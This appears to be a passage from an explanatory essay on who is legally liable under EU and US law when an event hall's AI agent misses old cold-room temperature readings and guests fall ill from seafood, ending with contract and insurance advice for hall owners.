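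| Who might owe the guests | On what ground | Evidence that would decide it | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's provider | The agent accepted an old reading as current | The log, with the time of each reading | The hall connected a device the provider never approved |
| Maker of the thermometer or cold room | Old readings looked new, or no alarm sounded | The device's memory and its design documents | The device did what its manual says |
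| Food seller | The seafood was unsafe on arrival | The van's temperature record and a sample of the leftovers | The food was cold and sound at handover |
| Hall's owner | Nobody measured the food before serving it | The checklist and the caretaker's instructions | The provider promised reliable monitoring |
| Organiser | Careless serving | What the organiser knew at 18:00 | It was reasonable to rely on the hall |

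The timestamps on the repeated readings in the log could decide between two of these defendants. If they show the time of the last real measurement, the agent had evidence that the readings were old and failed to act on it. If each reading has a new timestamp, even an agent that checked for old data might have accepted it as current. The guests also need medical tests that link their illness to the seafood, which is why caterers often keep a portion of each dish.

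Under the Product Liability Directive, guests don't have to explain how an AI agent works. Once a guest shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the guest only has to show that a defect, or its link to the illness, is likely. Manufacturers can contest all these presumptions.

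If several manufacturers are liable for the same harm, each owes the guests the full amount, and they divide the cost among themselves afterwards. The caretaker's skipped check would not reduce what the manufacturers owe, and a clause in the terms of service can't reduce it either.

The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, so ordering the wrong food gives no basis for a claim. The organiser could arguably claim for the spoiled seafood, since it was their private property and a defective product may have ruined it. A company that had bought the same seafood could not claim, because only natural persons can.

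### The owner as manufacturer

The table lists the hall's owner as liable only for carelessness, but this may be wrong. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who has a product designed, or who develops one for their own use. An owner who rents out the hall commercially and pays a builder to combine a language model, a harness and some devices may well fit this definition. So may a business that sells someone else's agent under its own name.

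Someone who uses a finished agent as sold is less likely to become its manufacturer than someone who assembles one. But an owner can also become the manufacturer of a finished agent by substantially modifying it, for example by connecting it to a lock its maker didn't anticipate, and then putting it into commercial service.

Which law applies also depends on the product's date. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover only products that first go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules, which don't clearly cover software, continue to apply to older products. A cold room from 2019 and an agent from January 2027 would therefore come under different laws for harm caused by the same dinner. The agent's date can also change, because a product counts as new if a software update substantially modifies it. Switching to a different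 model could be such an update if it adds a hazard that the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment.

### Food, staff and machines

Product liability law lets people claim compensation after a product harms them. A hall also has legal duties to meet before any harm occurs, and showing that it breached them can help a guest prove a claim.

The EU's general food law of 2002 bars food businesses from putting unsafe food on the market, and EU hygiene rules require them to maintain the cold chain and identify the points where food can become dangerous. A food business cannot hand these duties to an AI agent. The rules are meant for operations with some continuity and organisation, so a hall that caters every weekend is probably covered, while friends who cook for one anniversary probably are not.

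Under a 1989 directive, an employer likewise stays responsible for its workers' safety even if it brings in outside help. Employers who share a workplace must coordinate. So if the hall's robot mops the floor and the caterer's waiter slips, both businesses have to explain what they arranged. Andon Labs had the employer's responsibility in Stockholm because it, not Mona, employed the staff whose conditions the labour inspectors examined.

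Most of the rules for machines and AI systems take effect after this Saturday in late 2026:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act's transparency rules, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses, such as managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | Its rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, and the latest date for equivalent rules on machinery |

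The AI Act dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and those for high-risk systems are later than the original ones. For machinery, EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, gives 20 January 2027. Some guides still give 14 January, the date that the *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* in the Official Journal of the European Union replaced.

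The Machinery Regulation covers commercial cleaning robots but generally not household vacuum cleaners. According to the European Parliament, an independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. That could include a learned system that stops a robot when someone is in front of it, but would not include an agent that only tells the robot when to start. For details, manufacturers turn to standards such as IEC 63327 for commercial floor-cleaning machines, ISO 13482 for personal care robots and ISO 10218 for industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025. Standards are mostly voluntary, but a court may use them to judge how much safety people could expect.

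The AI Act will probably impose few requirements on the hall's agent. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists employment and the management of workers among the high-risk uses. Asking the caretaker to open a door is unlikely to qualify, but ranking waiters by past performance and assigning their shifts might. AI can also be high-risk as a "safety component" of certain regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that automation or convenience alone is not a safety function, but its definition still includes a component whose failure endangers health. A cold-room agent could meet that definition, but a cold room does not normally need the third-party assessment that would make the agent high-risk.

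The same amendment moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. Ståhl and Romani (2026), two European trade union officials, object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves safeguards for workers uncertain until 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a person and keeps no record that could show why. Their example also exposes a gap in product liability. Courts presume a product is defective when it lacks legally required logging, but that presumption can't apply until the law requires the log.

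### When every part works as designed

Each maker in the seafood case can give a reason for its design. Waiting for a person after a power fault protects the compressor from damage. Repeating the last reading covers short radio gaps. An agent that questioned every reading would call the caretaker constantly. Together, these three choices let a warm room go unnoticed for three hours.

A court could still find the agent defective, because its provider should have foreseen that readings might be old. Such a finding is harder if the owner bought the parts separately, since nobody sold the combination. The maker of the cold room has control over the agent, and so liability for it as a component, only once the maker authorises or consents to the connection. Merely offering an interface that the agent can connect to doesn't make the maker liable.

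A good claim can also fail because the cause is uncertain. Suppose the experts agree that exactly one product was defective, and put the chance at 40% for the agent, 35% for the thermometer and 25% for the cold room. If the court requires a probability above 50%, the guests lose against all three makers, although one of them is certainly liable. The Directive's easier standard may not help, because a court could well decide that 40% is not "likely". In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission proposed a rule that the Directive does not contain. If companies supply products as one commercial and technological unit, and the victim can show that some part of the unit caused the harm but not which part, all the suppliers would be liable together.

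The hall's joint log might show what caused the harm, but the guests can't be sure of getting it. The duty to disclose evidence falls on the defendant. If the guests sue only the agent's provider, the hall is a third party, and national law decides whether it must hand anything over.

### How the United States differs

American law is clearer about the orders an AI agent places than about the software itself. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state but New York has adopted, recognises contracts that electronic agents form without a person reviewing them. Buyers have no general federal right to cancel online purchases.

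Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. For debit cards, a payment by someone to whom the customer gave the card generally counts as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. The law is unsettled on whether this rule applies to an AI agent that has the card number. If it does, the customer could bear the whole loss when the agent makes a payment because of a forged email.

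Product liability is state law, and courts disagree on whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design. The guests would have an easier claim against a business that sold them unsafe food, since most states hold such sellers strictly liable. They could also demand documents in pretrial discovery, including from the hall, so they would have a better chance of seeing the log than in many European countries.

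### Should one operator answer for everything?

European politicians disagree about whether the existing rules are enough. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in a parliamentary debate in October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The AI Act would do little for the eight guests, because it regulates systems and fines companies but doesn't compensate anybody. The Product Liability Directive is better support for Kokalari's view that the existing rules are enough.

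Bringing back the withdrawn directive would not solve the hall's problem either. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in claims based on fault, but a guest would still have had to find the party at fault. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist MEP, discusses the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of suppliers with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

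A more direct solution is to make one operator answer for the whole system. The European Parliament proposed a version of this for high-risk AI in 2020. Operators would have had to carry insurance and pay up to €2 million for death or injury, even when they were not at fault. The proposal covered both the person who runs the system and benefits from it and the company that provides continuous backend support. Several European countries already have a similar arrangement for cars. A pedestrian injured because a car's brakes failed claims from the owner's insurer, which can then pursue the brake manufacturer.

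Those who think existing law suffices can answer that a guest may already recover full damages from any one liable manufacturer. They can also say that holding a single operator liable gives the other parties less reason to be careful, and that it makes little sense for a village hall to pay for a software company's mistake. Ståhl and Romani similarly want responsibility to stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology, rather than shift to workers.

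These are good reasons to let the operator recover its costs from the makers, but they don't help a guest who can't prove that any product was defective. Whoever connected the agent to the cold room can test how the two work together, and guests can't. For halls run as businesses, the case for holding a named operator liable is therefore stronger, provided insurance is compulsory. Without that requirement, guests would know whom to sue, but the operator might be unable to pay. Volunteers who use a finished agent for one evening should not be liable, and the provider is the better choice in their case.

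### What to settle beforehand

Until the law names an operator, the parties can do so by contract. The agreement between the owner, the organiser, the agent's provider and whoever installs the devices should settle at least the following:

1. Which business answers to guests first, and how it recovers its costs from the others. The contract can divide the bill among the parties but cannot take away a guest's rights.
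2. Who pays for a wrong order, a duplicate order and a payment caused by a forged message, since product liability covers none of these.
3. Which devices and which model the provider has approved, who tests the combination after an update, and who may refuse the update.
4. Who measures the food before serving it, whatever the agent reports.
5. Who keeps the log and the signed mandates, and how quickly each party must hand them over after an accident.

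A month is too short for some of these records. Illness from listeria, a bacterium that can grow in chilled smoked fish, may take up to 70 days to appear, and a guest then has three years to start a product liability claim. The hall should keep orders, temperatures and device messages long enough to cover both periods. It can still delete the caretaker's arrival times after a month if nothing has gone wrong.

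The owner should send the insurer a written description of the agent and ask whether the policy covers the seafood case from beginning to end. Many cyber policies exclude bodily injury, and some general liability policies exclude losses that start with software, so a hall with both can still have no cover if a wrong reading makes a guest ill. In January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard wording that American insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The owner should check for such a clause at every renewal.

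The policy should also cover temporary staff and people the agent hires, and state whether changing the model or skipping a temperature check ends the cover. The sum insured should be based on the worst injury that could result, not the size of the order. Eight guests who are ill for a few days might cost €20,000, but one with permanent kidney damage could cost many times that. The agent's €700 card limit would not reduce either amount.
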